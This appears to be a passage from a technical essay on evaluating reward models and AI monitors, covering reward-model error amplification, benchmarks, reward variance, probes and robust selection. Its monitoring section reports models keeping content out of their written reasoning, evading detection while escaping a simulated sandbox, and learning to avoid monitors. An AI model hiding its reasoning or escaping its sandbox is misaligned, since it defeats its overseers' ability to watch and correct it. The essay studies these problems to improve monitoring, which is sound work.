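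Strong training also magnifies rare flaws. Suppose 1 in 10,000 reference outputs contains an invented citation, and one reward model scores each of these outputs 6. After training, invented citations will appear in 2.4% of outputs if β is 1, and in 69% if β is 0.5. A sample of 1,000 reference outputs has about a 90% chance of containing none, in which case the reweighted grades won't reveal the problem. An ordinary accuracy test on pairs of reference outputs would also miss it, because the flaw affects only about 2 pairs in 10,000.

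Reweighting is less useful here than it was for the document classifiers, even at the same effective sample size. Classifiers A and B shared one set of weights, but each reward model has its own, so less of the error cancels in the comparison. With 10,000 graded outputs, reweighting can probably compare candidates at a β of 1. At a β of 0.5 it can detect only large differences, and at 0.25 it is useless.

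The formula also assumes that training reaches its optimum, but in practice training often stops earlier. The developer could get the correct weights by comparing how probable each output is under the trained model and the reference model. But that requires training the model first, and grading some of the trained model's new outputs is then simpler.

Higuchi and colleagues study the choice of the penalty β in a simplified mathematical setting. Lowering β raises the reward that training could achieve but also amplifies the reward model's errors, so only a certain range of β works well. The range narrows when the weights used to fit the reward model come from an imperfect proxy for the true reward. The best β can therefore differ between candidate reward models, so a developer should choose the two together.

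### Choosing the best of several answers

Best-of-N sampling uses a reward model without any further training. The language model writes N answers, and the user sees the one with the highest score. If no scores are tied, the effective share is (2N − 1)/N² for any distribution of scores, or about 12% for 16 answers. This is a moderate shift, with about the same effective share as training with a β of 0.69.

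Reward models are also easier to compare because they all choose from the same answers. A developer can grade the whole set once, then look up the grade of each candidate's pick. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) did this for 113 reward models to test whether a benchmark could predict the results. They used 16 answers to each question from tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. On most of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts, a reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four. Average benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with average best-of-16 performance. As with earlier correlations over large pools, this doesn't show that the benchmark can separate the top few models.

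Training results were much harder to predict. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, which started with an average score of 54.1 over nine tasks. The well-matched reward models had benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5, but all of them raised the language model to about the same level, close to the 60.3 of a version trained on the same preference data without a reward model. Above a fairly low threshold, a reward model's benchmark score made little difference to how well the trained language model performed.

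A mismatch between the reward model and the language model mattered more. Reward models trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares a base model with Tulu but went through different later training, often failed to improve the language model even when they had top benchmark scores. Results were also worse when the reward model and language model were trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model instead of using the finished reward model. A developer choosing among recipes then has to train a reward model with each one before testing it.

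Benchmarks can be a poor guide even for best-of-N sampling when quality depends on the user. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao et al., 2026) tested whether reward models prefer answers that suit a particular person. Across six reward models, the rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the quality of the resulting answers was 0.26 for best-of-16 sampling and 0.37 for training. Both correlations were higher than those for two earlier benchmarks, but with six models neither is distinguishable from zero.

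The best type of reward model can also depend on its use. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares models that score a complete solution with models that score every step. Scoring every step often works better for choosing among finished solutions to multi-step problems. Its advantage is less clear in training, where a language model may learn to exploit errors in the step scores.

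### Why the most accurate reward model may teach slowly

Accuracy measures how often a reward model ranks two answers correctly, but not how far apart it scores them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that the size of these differences limits the speed of training. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores across the answers that the language model currently gives to a prompt. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

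(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

if the other features of the training setup stay the same. Suppose a language model gives two answers to a prompt equally often. One reward model scores them 0.50 and 0.51, while another scores them 0.2 and 0.8. Both rank the answers correctly, but the variances are 0.000025 and 0.09. The minimum training time is about 15 times longer with the first reward model.

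Razin and colleagues also show that training on a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training on one that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly. Training on the inaccurate model can still work if it gives a high score to a good answer that the language model already produces fairly often. They prove this for a simplified language model with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer. In experiments with real language models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a reward model sometimes worked better than training on the true reward, because the reward model's scores varied more.

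Reward variance also depends on the language model. A reward model that only separates terrible answers from mediocre ones may be useful for training a weak model, but it will give nearly equal scores to everything a strong model writes. No single ranking of reward models can be right for every language model, so the developer should measure both accuracy and variance on answers from the model they plan to train. Measuring variance requires no human labels, so it is an easy way to rule out reward models that would make training too slow.

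High variance is not always desirable. In the earlier example, giving invented citations a score of 6 would increase the variance slightly and make the language model worse.

### Monitors and the models they watch

Developers now commonly use one AI model to monitor another. The monitor reads the other model's actions, written reasoning or both, and can block an action before it does harm. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the term monitorability for how well people can tell what an AI system is doing from such evidence. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood.

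Monitors are hard to compare, first because developers have few real cases of serious misbehaviour. When AISI built a monitor to detect cheating in its own tests, it estimated the miss rate from examples that people had found by hand. Suppose a developer has 30 such examples and a monitor misses three. Its estimated miss rate is 10%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 27%, so another monitor that misses six might be just as good. People also tend to find the more obvious cases, so both monitors probably miss a larger share in practice.

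A developer can stage more cases, but models may recognise them, as GPT-5.2 did when shown transcripts of ordinary tests. A model that recognises a test may behave well, leaving the monitor nothing to detect. It may also misbehave openly because it has been told to, and a monitor that catches open misbehaviour may miss an agent that is trying to hide it. If some candidate monitors rely on this openness more than others, a developer who compares them on staged cases can rank them wrongly.

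The monitored model also changes with every release. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, December 2026) reported that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

Models are getting better at keeping things out of their written reasoning, which mainly affects monitors that read it. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra could, without writing down any steps, solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled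 to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

Monitors that read only actions have also become less reliable. In another AISI test, described by 凤凰网科技, models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

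These results show that a miss rate measured on last year's models can be far too low for this year's, but they don't show which type of monitor is better. If the two types weaken at different speeds, their ranking can change too. Training a model against a monitor also changes the monitor's inputs, because the model may learn to avoid detection instead of behaving better. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) says the ability to monitor written reasoning may be fragile, and recommends that developers consider how their decisions will affect it.

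### Rehearsing a change of model

A developer can estimate how well a monitor will work on a new model by treating each monitored model as a domain, holding it out, and testing the monitor on it. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) does this for probes. A probe normally works only on the model it was trained for, because other models use different internal coordinates. Bakker and Louizos instead describe each input by how similar its activations are to those of several hundred fixed examples, called anchors. Every model can process the same anchors, so a probe trained on one model can run on another without new labels.

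To choose a probe for a new model, they test each existing probe on the other labelled models and pick the one with the highest average AUC. One task was to predict which answers a separate safety classifier, Llama Guard, would label unsafe. On prompts from the dataset BeaverTails, the results were:

| Watched model | AUC of the chosen probe | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models in the original pool, each held out in turn | 0.864 | 0.046 |
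| OLMo-3-7B | 0.792 | 0.030 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.630 | 0.075 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.575 | 0.126 |

Probes trained on the watched model itself averaged 0.949 in the original pool. The rehearsal therefore estimated the loss fairly well for similar models but underestimated it for new families. The figures for new families are rough because safer models produce fewer unsafe answers on which to test their monitors. Only 1.0–4.8% of these models' answers were unsafe, which would be between 2 and 10 answers in a test set of 200 prompts.

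A probe can also fail even when the information it needs is still present. On the task of predicting whether a model would solve a mathematics problem, the chosen probes had an average AUC of 0.780 in the original pool but only 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B. A probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B reached about 0.79. A developer should therefore collect some labels from each new model before relying on an old monitor, and include newly trained monitors among the candidates.

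### Mix estimation with a separate mix for each candidate

Estimating the deployment mix from logs assumes that the mix doesn't depend on which model is deployed. That assumption is reasonable for a monitor that only records warnings, if nobody uses the warnings to train or restrict the agent. The developer can then run every candidate on the same logs, as with the document classifiers. If the monitor blocks actions, the logs record how agents behaved under the old monitor, and the mix may change under a new one.

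Correcting the counts with a confusion matrix also requires the distribution of inputs within each class to stay the same. Staged misbehaviour may look different from real misbehaviour, and a new model's misbehaviour may look different from an old one's. If so, a monitor's detection rate on staged cases is the wrong number to use in the correction.

Collecting fresh samples for each candidate avoids both problems. The developer can assign tasks at random to different monitors and have people review some of the results from each group. Reviewers need to check unflagged tasks as well as flagged ones, since otherwise they won't find the monitor's misses. If misbehaviour is very rare, even a large trial may contain too few cases to compare miss rates. A trial also can't show slow reactions, such as how the next version of the agent changes after developers train it on the monitor's warnings.

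### Reweighting in small steps

Importance weighting fails for strongly trained language models because old samples hardly overlap with the new outputs. Grading fresh samples is far more efficient. At a β of 0.5, 400 new outputs give about the same precision as 22,000 reweighted old ones. But the developer first has to train a language model with each reward model, so it makes sense to eliminate weak reward models beforehand with benchmarks and best-of-N sampling.

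The developer can also train in stages and choose the reward model again after each one. With normally distributed scores, moving from the reference model to a β of 0.5 raises the average score by 2. If the developer splits this into four steps that each raise the average by 0.5, and grades new outputs after each step, the effective share in every step is exp(−0.25), or 78%, compared with 1.8% for a single jump. The developer can use the latest grades to compare reward models for the next step, and stop if output quality starts to fall while scores keep rising.

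Repeated reselection can settle on a stable choice that isn't optimal, or never settle, as with the two monitors. The developer should therefore record how each candidate performed on its own inputs, and compare those records before switching again. Old records become less useful when the watched model changes.

### Robust selection with a limited set

Worst-case selection doesn't need the exact distribution, but it does need an uncertainty set large enough to include the reaction. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, trained reward models for the worst case within a given distance of the training data. They measured distance by total variation, which is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Accuracy on RewardBench, an earlier benchmark, depended heavily on this distance:

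| Radius of the uncertainty set | Average accuracy | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (ordinary training) | 72.3% | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 72.7% | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 72.9% | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 61.0% | 4.0 |
| 1.0 | 46.4% | 8.7 |

The gain at 0.2 is small enough to be due to chance, although accuracy on reasoning questions rose from 66.8% to 71.4%. At larger radii, the method did much worse than ordinary training. With a radius of 1, the worst case puts all the weight on the hardest example in each batch, which may be mislabeled. The best radius also depended on the training method. When Mandal and colleagues trained language models directly on preferences, radii of 0.4 and 0.8 gave the best results on two other tests.

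Mandal and colleagues designed their sets for changes in users' prompts, but the changes that training makes to a language model's outputs can be much larger. If scores are normally distributed, the total variation distance between the outputs before and after training is about 0.2 when β is 2, 0.38 when β is 1 and 0.68 when β is 0.5. The comparison is rough because the sets cover a different kind of change, but it suggests that a radius of 0.2 protects against only mild training. A set large enough for strong training may make the reward model worse.

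Limiting how much the inputs react may be easier than enlarging the set. A developer can fix how far training may move the language model and compare the reward models on outputs at that limit. For monitors, the developer can limit the reaction by restricting the agent's environment. AISI's monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions, so a sandbox that blocks the simpler routes would leave mainly attempts that this monitor is good at catching. The developer should then compare the monitors again in that sandbox, because one that looked worse before may catch more of the remaining attempts.
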